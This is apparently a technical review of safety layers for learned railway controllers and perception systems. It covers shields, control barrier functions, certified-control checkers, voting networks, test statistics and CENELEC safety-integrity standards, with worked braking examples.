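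Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate that these shields also never interfere with a controller that is already safe. A shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a state from which no later choice is sure to prevent the accident, and a safe controller would never take such an action.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or correct its choice afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call the first arrangement a pre-shield and the second a post-shield. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can distort training because the controller may receive a reward for an action it did not choose.

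Pranger and Könighofer tested a pre-shield set to allow no risk on a small grid, where a controller had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled. The controller earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point if the adversary caught it. Over five training runs, the shielded controller quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid it effectively. So the shield helped the controller learn the task as well as stay safe. But the software lists the model's states one by one, so it runs into the same state explosion as a model checker and works only for small models.

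### A train that must stop in time

Speed and distance on a real railway are continuous, but the reasoning is the same. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before the end of its movement authority. Suppose it travels at speed v, has d metres left and can brake at a rate b. It can stop in time if:

> v² / 2b ≤ d

For a train at 30 m/s with assumed braking of 0.7 m/s², the left side is 900 / 1.4, or 643 m. This does not mean that the controller may do as it likes until 643 m. The shield checks the train only once per cycle of T seconds, so before it accepts an acceleration a, it has to make sure that the train could still stop after a whole cycle of it:

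> vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)² / 2b ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance that the train covers during the cycle, and the last is its braking distance afterwards. With a cycle of 1 second, the shield decides as follows:

| Command for the next second | Distance needed | 700 m left | 690 m left | 660 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 0.5 m/s² | 695 m | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Coast | 673 m | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
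| Brake at 0.7 m/s² | 643 m | Allow | Allow | Allow |

If the controller commands acceleration with 690 m left, the shield replaces that command with one from the safe set. Feng and colleagues suggest full braking as the replacement because it is always available, although coasting would also be safe here. If the train coasts, it has 660 m left a second later, and the shield then allows only braking of at least about 0.3 m/s².

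The proof relies on an invariant: the train's braking distance, v²/2b, never exceeds the distance remaining, d. Full braking preserves this because both distances shrink by the same amount as the train moves. The shield allows any other command only after checking that it preserves the invariant for the whole cycle. The proof would be the same if the controller were a neural network trained for speed, energy use and passenger comfort.

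But the proof uses a braking rate of 0.7 m/s². If the true rate is 0.6, the train needs 750 m to stop. At 700 m the shield still allows it to accelerate, although it can no longer stop before the limit. If the train coasts from 690 m to 660 m and then brakes as hard as it can, it passes the limit at about 10 m/s and stops 90 m beyond it, even though the shield has applied its rule correctly at every step.

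### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often describe the safe set with a function h of the plant's state x, chosen so that h(x) is zero or more exactly when the state is safe. The function is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, there is some available command u for which:

> dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with γ > 0. The margin h can then shrink at a rate of at most γh, so it cannot fall below zero. A safety filter takes the learned controller's command and sends the plant the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

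For the train, the margin is h = d − v²/2b, and the inequality becomes:

> a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 690 m the train has a margin of 47 m, and with γ = 1 per second it may accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s². If the controller outputs 0.5 m/s², the filter reduces it to 0.4. At 660 m the train must brake at at least 0.3 m/s², and at 643 m it must brake fully. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

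The guarantee assumes that the inequality holds at every instant, so a computer that updates its command once a second needs an extra margin. An error in b is as harmful as before.

### A shield compared with an interlocking

| | Interlocking | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | Routes, points, signals and track occupancy | How the plant moves after a command, including the worst response |
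| Who writes the rules | Engineers write the rules and site data, and a prover can check them | Engineers write the model and the forbidden states, and an algorithm derives the rules |
| What happens after a refusal | The request lapses and the equipment stays as it was | The shield sends another command at once |

For the junction at P, engineers using the shield algorithm would describe how the points, signals and trains can behave, and list derailments as forbidden states. They would not need to write a rule about locking. The algorithm would find that moving P while a train is in J causes a derailment, and that moving P away from the main line while S1 is green could cause one. It would then rule out both actions. Like the induction proof, it would miss the collision from behind.

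In the work of Feng and colleagues, experts themselves write the rule for accelerating and then prove it, much as signalling engineers do. This takes more effort, but it works for continuous speeds and distances, where there are infinitely many states and they cannot all be listed.

The railway system most like a shield is automatic train protection, which also relies on a model, in this case of braking, and overrides the driver. Railways could therefore constrain a learned train driver with a kind of system they already use, while the interlocking would constrain a learned signaller.

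### Shields that adapt to measurements

An engineer who doesn't know how well a train brakes can design the shield for the worst case. If the shield is designed for braking of only 0.5 m/s², the train at 30 m/s has to start braking 900 m before the limit, even on days when it could stop in 643 m. Feng and colleagues instead start the shield with a cautious braking figure and relax it as measurements come in.

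For simplicity, suppose the braking rate is constant and is the only unknown. Each measurement of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the shield's figure is too high. The shield must then subtract 4.75 × 0.1/√n from the average of n measurements. If the average is 0.7 m/s², the shield can assume only about 0.22 m/s² after one measurement, but about 0.65 m/s² after a hundred, which reduces the braking distance to 692 m.

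The chance of one in a million counts against a safety budget, a total probability of error that the designer fixes in advance. Once the shield has used up the budget, it keeps its latest bounds and stops refining them from noisy measurements. A learned policy may decide how much of the budget to use at a time and which measurements to combine, but only without access to their values. The shield also never uses the same measurement in two different cycles. Without these rules, the policy could choose readings that made the brakes look better than they are, and the stated probabilities would be wrong.

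Feng and colleagues prove that, with these precautions, an entire run stays safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The theorem again requires the plant to start in a safe state and to match the model except in the unknown quantities.

They tested the method in simulation on trains, a robot and an aircraft. For each task they trained one controller without a shield, one with the adaptive shield and one with a fixed, cautious shield:

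| Task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed shield | Average crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a single hilly line | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied lines with irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The shielded controllers never crashed during training or testing. The unshielded aircraft controller still crashed an average of 25 times in 10,000 test steps after training. Because the simulators satisfied the shields' assumptions, the absence of crashes mostly confirms that the software works as proved. The scores are more informative. On the varied lines, the fixed shield lowered the train's score by 4.2 points out of 10, and the adaptive shield lowered it by 0.9. The shields increased computing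 time during training by at most 15%.

Even a very small budget adds up over a long training period. On the varied lines, the budget was one in ten million per episode (one simulated journey). Training took 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so there were at least 4,000 episodes. The theorem therefore allows a chance of about 1 in 2,500, or somewhat more, that something goes wrong at some point during training.

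A more serious weakness is that the unknown quantity may change. A shield that has measured the brakes on dry rail will have the wrong figure when the train reaches wet leaves. The version for irregular slopes handles gradual change by making its estimate more cautious as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. But it needs a known limit on how quickly the slope can vary along the line. An engineer would need a similar limit for rail adhesion, which can drop within a few metres where a patch of leaves begins.

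The requirements may change too, and they can cover more than safety. A train that never moves satisfies every safety requirement discussed so far. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a shield that also enforces progress, such as a robot's repeated return to a charging station. It works with a trained controller that gives each possible action a probability. The shield raises the probabilities of actions that lead towards the charging station, and an operator can strengthen this effect while the robot runs, for example when the battery is low. The shield can also adapt if somebody adds a wall or a motor fails.

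Anand and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated factory robot. They also proved that a weak enough push barely reduces the controller's reward if the robot can always return to where it has been. But the shield guarantees only that progress happens eventually, with no deadline.

### Shields that accept some risk

In a plant with random disturbances, almost every action may carry a tiny chance of an accident. A classical shield accepts no risk, so it would block nearly every action. A shield can instead block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1%.

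Pranger and Könighofer tried shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a grid where slippery tiles ran beside lava and the controller had a 10% chance of slipping in certain directions. With either threshold, the controller fell into the lava only a few times during training. An unshielded controller also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling in throughout training.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the risk over the whole run. The shield calculates the chance that the controller ever falls in if it takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. But the controller may instead take another 1% risk at the next step. If it does so a hundred times, its chance of falling in is 63%.

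Heck and colleagues set out to build shields that limit the risk of the whole run. They first proved that any such shield must have a drawback. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the accepted risk is 50%. A coin toss sends a train to place A or place B, and at each place the controller can choose a safe action or one that always causes a crash.

- A controller that is reckless only at A crashes half the time, which is acceptable.
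- A controller that is reckless only at B also crashes half the time.
- A controller that is reckless at both always crashes.

When the train arrives at A, the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done at B. If it allows the reckless action at both places, it allows the controller that always crashes. If it blocks the action at either place, it interferes with a controller whose overall risk was acceptable. So no shield can both limit the risk and avoid interfering with every acceptable controller. This conflict disappears when the accepted risk is zero, because both reckless actions are then unacceptable.

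The team solves this by giving up some permissiveness. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It records the actions the controller attempts and adds a permission only if the total risk stays within the limit, even under the worst controller those permissions would allow. In the coin example, it might allow the reckless action at A, but it would then have to refuse it at B permanently.

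It may add permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, it would allow the reckless action at A whenever the train reached A and at B whenever the train reached B, and the train would always crash.

Heck and colleagues compared shields on small simulated tasks, including a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that manages its battery and a delivery drone. These are results for controllers that had been trained with no regard for safety:

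| Task and accepted risk | Classical shield: actions allowed | Threshold per decision: actual risk, actions allowed | New shield: actual risk, actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Battery, 5% | 77% | 48%, 100% | 5%, 84% |
| Drone, 20% | 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% |

On the battery task, the shield with a threshold per decision had no effect, and the risk was almost ten times the limit. The new shield kept the risk within the limit on all three tasks and allowed more actions than the classical one. It also answered at least 700 queries per second, which would be fast enough for a train that needs a decision every second.

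These figures all depend on a model with the correct probabilities. Without one, engineers can estimate the safe set from data, as Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. Their algorithm also starts with all the permitted states and shrinks the set until it stops changing. It keeps a state if some way of choosing actions from there has a probability of at least 1 − ε of keeping the plant inside the set for N steps.

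The resulting guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is that the plant leaves a correct set by chance, which has a probability of up to ε in every N steps. With ε = 1% and N = 100, the chance that it has left the set can approach 10% after 1,000 steps. The second is that the set itself is wrong because the data happened to be misleading. Collecting more data reduces the second probability but does not change the plant's own randomness.

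Hashimoto and colleagues prove their confidence level for a safe set fixed before anyone looks at the data. A shield that keeps enlarging its safe set during operation uses the same data to choose the set and to check it. They therefore present the self-updating version as a practical template, and it needs a further argument before anyone can certify it.

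## What if the safety layer depends on what a learned system sees?

A shield that stops a train short of an obstacle needs the obstacle's location. Driverless metros mostly avoid this problem because they run on tracks closed to the public. They have operated since the 1980s, when Kobe in Japan and Lille in France opened theirs. Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that these metros need special communication equipment on both the train and the track, whereas autonomous trains are meant to run on existing lines without modification.

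On an open line, people trespass, trees fall and cars stop on level crossings. Some lines also have no equipment to transmit a signal's colour to the train, so somebody has to look at the signal. The interlocking still keeps other trains off the route, but track circuits do not detect obstacles such as a cow. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes a German research project on driverless regional trains. The project's engineers assume that detecting obstacles in such surroundings currently requires machine learning.

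An interlocking can reject unsafe route requests from a learned controller because it has its own information about the track. A learned obstacle detector instead supplies the information that the braking software relies on. If the detector reports a clear track when a car is standing on it, the software calculates correctly from the wrong distance, and the train hits the car.

*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a note from the French railway safety authority, EPSF, illustrates why the type of error matters. In its example, a detector classifies what is ahead of the train. The train makes an emergency stop for a person, animal, tree or rock, but accelerates to the maximum permitted speed for smoke, because a train that stopped beside a fire could catch fire too. The train would still stop if the detector mistook a rock for a tree, but it would speed up if the detector mistook a person for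 smoke. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) add in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that average performance can hide rare situations in which a learned function consistently does badly.

### Checking an answer instead of finding it

The Simplex design does not solve this, because its backup controller normally relies on the same perception software as the main one. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) considered giving the monitor its own simple perception system in *Certified Control*, but concluded that it would be either too crude or too complicated to verify. For example, a monitor that reacts to a few nearby laser reflections will stop a car for snowflakes, and one that requires many will let it drive into a motorcycle.

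Their alternative is to require the complicated software to supply evidence, called a certificate, with every action it proposes. A small monitor checks the certificate. This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as when a prover checks an invariant suggested by a language model. In a related paper, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues call the checker an "interlock".

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues built one for a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam up to that point. The main software selects reflections that cover the cross-section of the lane ahead and leaves out those it attributes to snow. The monitor checks that:

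1. Every selected point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The points reach the edges of the lane.
3. The gaps between points are no wider than a fixed limit.

If all three hold, the stopping distance contains no obstacle that is both taller and wider than the gaps. The sensor in this design also signs its readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but cannot forge new ones.

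The team tried this on a model car, with confetti as snow, and the monitor let the car continue. They then made the main software wrongly discard reflections from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the certificate, so the monitor rejected it. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand, while the software that prepared the certificates had 2,162, including libraries. A tall, thin pole could still fit between the points.

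### The UIC and CLEARSY study

The French company CLEARSY applied the idea to trains in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes how it works:

1. A camera at the front of the train takes a picture, and a neural network proposes a path along the visible track. The network is a U-Net, a type that sorts the pixels of an image into categories.
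2. A safety controller takes the picture from a second camera and looks for the edges of rails, but only along the two lines that the network proposed.
3. The controller checks whether the lines could be rails. They must be parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with no bend or slope sharper than the railway allows.
4. The controller calculates how far the path reaches and sends the train that distance. Without a valid path, it sends zero.

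The second camera also guards against a broken or misaligned camera, because the two pictures match only if both cameras work and point the right way. Lecomte (2025) reports in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* that the controller was developed with the B method and ran on a safety-grade computer.

CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game, in 10 passes through the set. The network was about 90% accurate, and Henon calls the training set a bit small and unbalanced. In most designs such a network would be far too unreliable for a safety function. Here the controller should reject a wrong path, so a network error usually causes an unnecessary stop. The train stops unless the network supplies evidence that the track is clear, just as it stops when a track circuit loses its current.

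CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety depends solely on the controller. The proof must show that the distance the controller sends never exceeds the true length of free track. Henon divides this into four claims: an accepted path really is free track, the distance formulas are right, the program implements them correctly, and the computer runs the program correctly. Formal proof suits the third claim well, but the first is about the physical world, and Henon supports it by arguing that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart.

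Simple geometry casts doubt on that. Suppose the camera is 2.5 m above the rails, on the centre line of a straight, level track. The lines of sight to the two rails start together at the camera and are 1,435 mm apart when they reach the ground. At a height of h metres, the gap between them is:

> 1,435 mm × (1 − h / 2.5)

At shoulder height, about 1.4 m, the gap is still 631 mm, so a person could stand between the rails, at any distance from the train, without hiding either rail. The checks Henon lists follow the rails, not the space between them, so they could all pass. A rock between the rails would also leave the lines unbroken, unlike a tree lying across both. The controller would need another check for this space, which is harder to write because no short formula describes what empty ballast looks like.

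A path can also be free but belong to the wrong track. A train approaching the junction from the single track meets a fork at the points P. Suppose P is set for the branch, a tree has fallen across the branch, and the network proposes the main line. The proposed path has the right gauge and curvature and nothing is on it, but P will send the train onto the branch. Henon notes only that multiple tracks involve some further details. The interlocking has the position of P, so one remedy would be to send that information to the train.

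The third difficulty is that distant objects cover very few pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a typical order of magnitude for a camera without zoom, rails 50 m away appear about 29 pixels apart. At 643 m, the braking distance from 30 m/s in the earlier example, they appear about 2 pixels apart, and a person half a metre wide covers less than one pixel. A checker cannot find an obstacle that the camera has not recorded. Henon acknowledges that accuracy is poor at long distances and that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

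Henon gives no figure for how often the controller accepted a wrong path, which would matter more for safety than the network's 90%. The study shows that engineers can build such a controller and keep it simple, but not that accepted paths are free of obstacles. Lecomte also describes the work as a proof of concept that needs more development before industrial use.

### When the checker rejects a stop signal

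A checker is less useful when the network's job is to report a danger. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, tested a checker on three German shunting signs, one meaning stop and two meaning proceed. All three contain a pair of half-circles and differ only in the angle, which the checker measures with conventional image processing. The test used 28,283 artificially generated images containing 43,638 signs. For the best of three networks, the checker cut false detections from 3,545 to 3, but also cut correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. It could not recover the nearly 17,000 signs the network missed, because there was no detection to check.

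Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, then put a checker of this kind into a simulated shunting yard. They combined it with a shield that knows from a map where the signals are and stops the train if the network detects none at an expected position. They ran 500 simulations of each arrangement:

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
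|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield, and a checker that ignores stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |

The unprotected train was safe only because it stopped almost at once for a stop signal that did not exist. More surprisingly, adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause by replaying the runs. The network correctly detected a proceed signal, which satisfied the shield. The signal then changed back to stop, the checker wrongly rejected the new detection, and the train ran past the signal. Rejecting a doubtful detection is safe only when that detection would have let the train move. The team restored most of the lost safety by exempting stop signals from the check.

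With the best arrangement that got the train moving, 17% of runs still ended in danger. The percentages don't predict accident rates, because the simulation picked video frames at random to match each situation and did not reproduce real journeys.

### Several networks that vote

Engineers can also compare several networks that do the same job. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three networks of different designs that mark the train's own track in a camera image. The system counts a pixel as track if at least two networks do. In a test on 2,328 images, the combined result matched the true track better than the best single network on 32% of the images, and worse than the worst one on only 13 images.

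Disagreement between the networks is also a useful warning. In one dark tunnel, one of the three networks found no track and reported the highest possible confidence, while the other two found parts of the track. The system therefore multiplies its confidence by the average overlap between the three answers, and a train could slow down when the result falls below a threshold.

But all three networks receive the same camera image and were trained on the same set of images. Glare, or a type of scene missing from the training set, could mislead all of them in the same way, and their agreement would keep the confidence high. Most of the test images were also simple, and the score measures overlap with the true track without distinguishing dangerous errors from harmless ones.

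Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte proposed in 2022 to confine learning to the train's perception and certify everything else conventionally. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops that proposal. A conventional program makes every decision to intervene with the brakes, and the interlocking grants movement authorities as it does today. A learned driving program may save energy within those limits. Only the modules that replace the driver's eyes and experience, such as those that detect obstacles and read signals, need a separate assessment under a newer standard for autonomous products.

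Each main perception module has two channels that work differently. They might be a neural network and conventional image processing, or a camera and radar. If one channel reads a signal as "halt" and the other as "go", the module reports "halt". If they keep disagreeing about whether there is an obstacle, the module reports a failure and the train goes into a restricted mode.

Peleska and colleagues calculate that three such two-channel modules, which must all agree, would wrongly report a clear track less than once in 10 million hours, even with cameras alone. Their probability model multiplies the channels' error rates, so the result depends on the assumption that the channels err independently. The team proposes a statistical test of that assumption for each module. They conclude that driverless freight trains and metros could be certified on open lines, but only up to 120 km/h, because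 nobody has published reliable failure figures for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They consider high-speed passenger trains without staff infeasible for now.

### How many tests would be enough?

A test record without errors gives only limited grounds for trusting a learned detector. A detector with error probability p passes n independent tests without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after n tests without an error, engineers can be 95% confident only that the error probability is below about 3/n.

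EPSF quotes a European design target of one failure in a billion hours for a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even the target for less severe accidents, one failure in 10 million hours, would take about 3,400 years. The testing can be spread across fleets and simulators, but Jackson and colleagues point out that any change to the software invalidates the earlier evidence. If the detector makes errors in testing, the target is even harder to demonstrate, because the uncertainty in a measured error rate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of tests. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many tests.

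The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real operation. Boucault and colleagues see no current prospect of formally proving a learned detector's accuracy, so they expect the case for it to be partly statistical. They ask how anyone could show that the training images represent the line where the train will run. They also expect accuracy to decline as cameras age or when the railway introduces a new signal design, so they want monitoring to continue after approval. They also want inputs recorded so that investigators can replay an accident. EPSF's note adds that learning must stop once the system enters service, or the replay would use a different network. The authority says it has no expertise in machine learning, and it presents most of its concerns as questions to developers.

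The safe.trAIn project answers the objection about numbers by setting a different target. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so Zeller measures the share of obstacles that the system misses instead of failures per hour. The project's goal is for the train to be as good as a driver overall, which it translates into missing about 1% of obstacles. By the same formula, 300 independent tests without a miss would be enough to support that rate.

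This makes testing practical, but the guarantee is much weaker. If a train met an obstacle once every 10,000 hours, a 1% miss rate would mean one missed obstacle every million hours. The 300 tests would also have to represent the obstacles trains actually meet, since detecting cows in daylight is little evidence that a system will detect children at night. So besides testing, the project combines learned and conventional detectors that use cameras and lidar, has experts examine whether a network reacts to the right features, and monitors for unfamiliar objects, such as a shopping cart on the track.

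CLEARSY's approach avoids the objection differently. Safety depends on whether the controller's checks are sufficient, while the network's error rate affects how often the train stops needlessly. Engineers can examine those checks on paper and find gaps, such as the one between the rails, without any test images. After closing such gaps, they still need evidence about how often a real scene containing an obstacle passes every check.

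## What do railway standards demand before a safety layer is trusted?

Before a European railway puts a new interlocking or train protection system into service, its developers have to present their safety evidence in a standard form. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, prescribes that form in three main standards. EN 50126 covers how engineers identify hazards and decide how rare each one has to be. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment and the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe for a stated use. EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It succeeds EN 50128, and national standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicts with it.

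### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a convenient example because its safety targets are public. They appear in UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023). UNISIG is a group of signalling manufacturers that writes ETCS specifications. For train protection, the steps are as follows:

1. The engineers state what the function is for. ETCS gives the driver the information needed to drive safely, and it enforces that information.
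2. They define the hazard. UNISIG's "core hazard" is that a train exceeds the safe speed or distance that ETCS has received.
3. They work out which failures could cause it. UNISIG's list for the on-board equipment includes 36 events in the central functions, 5 in the measurement of speed and distance, 13 at the connection to the train and 6 at the driver's display. Each supplier has to show how its product controls them.
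4. They set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency of dangerous failure that the function may have. UNISIG allows 1.0×10⁻⁹ per hour for the equipment on board and the same for the trackside equipment that the train meets on a typical journey. A third of each allowance goes to the transmission of messages between track and train.
5. They convert the rate into a safety integrity level (SIL), which determines how strictly the developers must work.

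EN 50129 links the levels to rates like this:

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Subtracting the share for transmission leaves a rate of 0.67×10⁻⁹ for the on-board equipment, which is below the lowest rate in the table. UNISIG prescribes the SIL 4 process for such rates.

A safety integrity level applies to a function, so one computer may perform functions with very different targets. In some modes, ETCS has no safe speed and distance to enforce, and the driver carries more of the responsibility. In these modes, UNISIG allows the display to fail to show a warning up to once in 10,000 hours, about 150,000 times as often as the on-board equipment may fail to protect the train.

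### What the budget means for a fleet

The two allowances add up to 2.0×10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for each train. Suppose a country has 1,000 ETCS trains and each runs for 5,000 hours a year:

> 1,000 trains × 5,000 hours × 2.0×10⁻⁹ per hour = 0.01 dangerous failures per year

That is one failure in a century, or a 26% chance of at least one in 30 years. With 10,000 trains, it would be one every ten years. The sum slightly overstates the number of separate failures because it counts a trackside fault once for every train it affects.

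These figures do not predict how many accidents will happen. A train that exceeds its authority may still stop before it hits anything, but the budget excludes many causes of accidents, including most mistakes by drivers and signallers. It also excludes the interlocking. UNISIG assumes that the information reaching ETCS is correct, so an authority based on a wrongly cleared route does not count as an ETCS failure.

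The calculation also assumes that an alert driver will sometimes notice when the on-board equipment displays something wrong, though UNISIG says it estimated this chance conservatively. A railway that replaced the driver with a learned controller would have to remove that assumption or justify it again. It would also have to check that its journeys still resembled the typical journey used in the calculation.

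### Hardware failures have a rate, but design faults do not

No practical test could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. Suppose two computers perform the same function and the system stops the train if they disagree. Each fails dangerously at a rate of λ per hour, and the system needs t hours to detect a failure and force a safe state. For a dangerous result, one computer must fail and the other must fail in the same way before the system has reacted:

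> hazard rate ≈ 2λ × λt = 2λ²t

If each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour. With a comparison every second, the hazard rate is about 6×10⁻¹⁴ per hour, far below the target. If staff compared the computers only once a day, the rate would be 4.8×10⁻⁹ per hour, about seven times the on-board allowance of 0.67×10⁻⁹.

Comparing the outputs of two computers works for random failures, such as a chip that wears out, but not for a mistake in the program, because both computers would make the same mistake at the same moment and their outputs would match. The CENELEC standard EN 50716 classes every software fault as systematic, meaning that it comes from the design and recurs whenever the same circumstances do. It also concedes that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety software, especially faults in the specification.

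EN 50129 requires engineers to calculate a rate for random hardware failures and to deal with design faults through the development process. The second part of EN 50126 makes the same division, and its international counterpart from the IEC covers random and systematic failures in separate clauses. A SIL 4 label on an interlocking therefore means that the hardware calculation met the target and that the developers followed the strictest procedures. It does not mean that anyone has measured the software at one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The procedures are only loosely linked to the target rate, since EN 50716 prescribes the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4 even though their tolerable rates differ by a factor of ten.

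A gap in the interlocking's rules is also a design fault, and it would be hard to estimate how often a learned controller would exploit one. Similarly, nobody can estimate how often deliberate attacks on the radio link will happen, so UNISIG handles them separately from its numerical targets.

### What the developers must do

EN 50716 has five levels of software integrity, from Basic Integrity through SIL 1 to SIL 4, the highest. For each level, CENELEC grades a long list of techniques as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or gives no recommendation. Developers who leave out a highly recommended technique normally have to justify the alternative in writing, unless they use a combination of techniques that CENELEC has pre-approved. The assessor then checks only whether they have applied that combination correctly.

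Formal proof of software components is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but not mandatory. Developers can instead use an approved combination of static analysis, in which a tool or a reviewer examines the code without running it, testing, and a measure of how much of the code the tests reach. For configuration data, engineers may likewise combine tables, functional tests, checklists and design reviews without proving the data correct. A SIL 4 certificate is therefore no evidence that anyone has proved an interlocking safe against every sequence of requests, and an operator who wants to connect a learned controller would have to ask for that proof separately.

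Component testing is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, even for developers who also supply a proof. Read literally, this requirement would rule out the approach taken on Paris Line 14, where engineers relied on proof and ran no unit tests on the safety-critical parts.

CENELEC also regulates who may check whose work. The person who designs a component must not be its tester. A validator must agree to the software's release, and at SIL 3 and SIL 4 the validator must not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team must also judge whether the software is fit for its purpose. These rules are meant to stop one misconception from passing every check and to protect the people who judge safety from commercial pressure.

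CENELEC allows the supplier to appoint an assessor from its own organisation, provided that the assessor is organisationally independent of everyone else in the project. Even an outside assessor can miss a gap in the design documents, as both the assessor and the client did on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

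Tools fall into three classes according to the damage that an error in them could do:

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing that reaches the running software | Text editor |
| T2 | Leave an existing defect undetected | Static analysis tool |
| T3 | Put a defect into the running software | Compiler |

By these definitions, a model checker is a T2 tool, and the generator that turned Line 14's B models into Ada is a T3 tool. A language model that writes interlocking data would also be T3.

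### Three safety cases and the conditions they pass on

A manufacturer would find it wasteful to argue from scratch for every junction, so EN 50129 divides the argument into three kinds of safety case. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018) is the Dutch publication of the edition that most current projects use. For the junction at P, the three would be:

- A generic product safety case for the interlocking computer and its basic software, without reference to any particular railway.
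- A generic application safety case for that computer together with one railway's signalling rules, covering a whole class of junctions.
- A specific application safety case for the junction at P, with its own configuration data, wiring and equipment.

Each case defines the system, reports on how the developers managed quality and safety, and gives the technical argument. That argument covers the effects of faults and the safety-related application conditions, which the next user must meet for the argument to hold. The product case might require a certain temperature range and a periodic hardware test. The generic application case might require that every exclusion in the route tables works in both directions. The specific case must show that the junction satisfies these conditions or pass them on to the staff who will operate and maintain it.

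CENELEC published a new edition of EN 50129, *Railway Application* (2026), in May 2026, and national bodies have until May 2029 to withdraw the old one. The main changes concern tests, tools, cybersecurity, electrical insulation and functions at Basic Integrity, not AI. In both editions, CENELEC wants railways in different countries to accept each other's approvals of generic products and generic applications, but not of specific applications. A Belgian railway could therefore rely on a German approval for the computer, but it would still need its own safety argument for its junction.

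### The conditions for a learned controller

Conditions of this kind usually take a human signaller for granted. In the table below, the left column gives plausible conditions for a conventional interlocking, and the right column shows how an engineer might rewrite them for a learned controller at P:

| With a signaller | With a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Only trained staff may operate the panel. | The controller may send only route requests and cancellations. Separate equipment discards everything else. |
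| Staff may release a locked route only after they have confirmed that the train has stopped. | The controller cannot send this command. A named person keeps the power to do so. |
| The panel accepts one request at a time. | Equipment outside the controller limits the number of requests per second. |
| A train runs over every track circuit at least once a day. | The traffic plan includes these runs even if they cause delay, and staff receive an alarm if one is missing. |
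| Staff receive training when the rules change. | A retrained network enters service only after somebody has checked it against all these conditions. |

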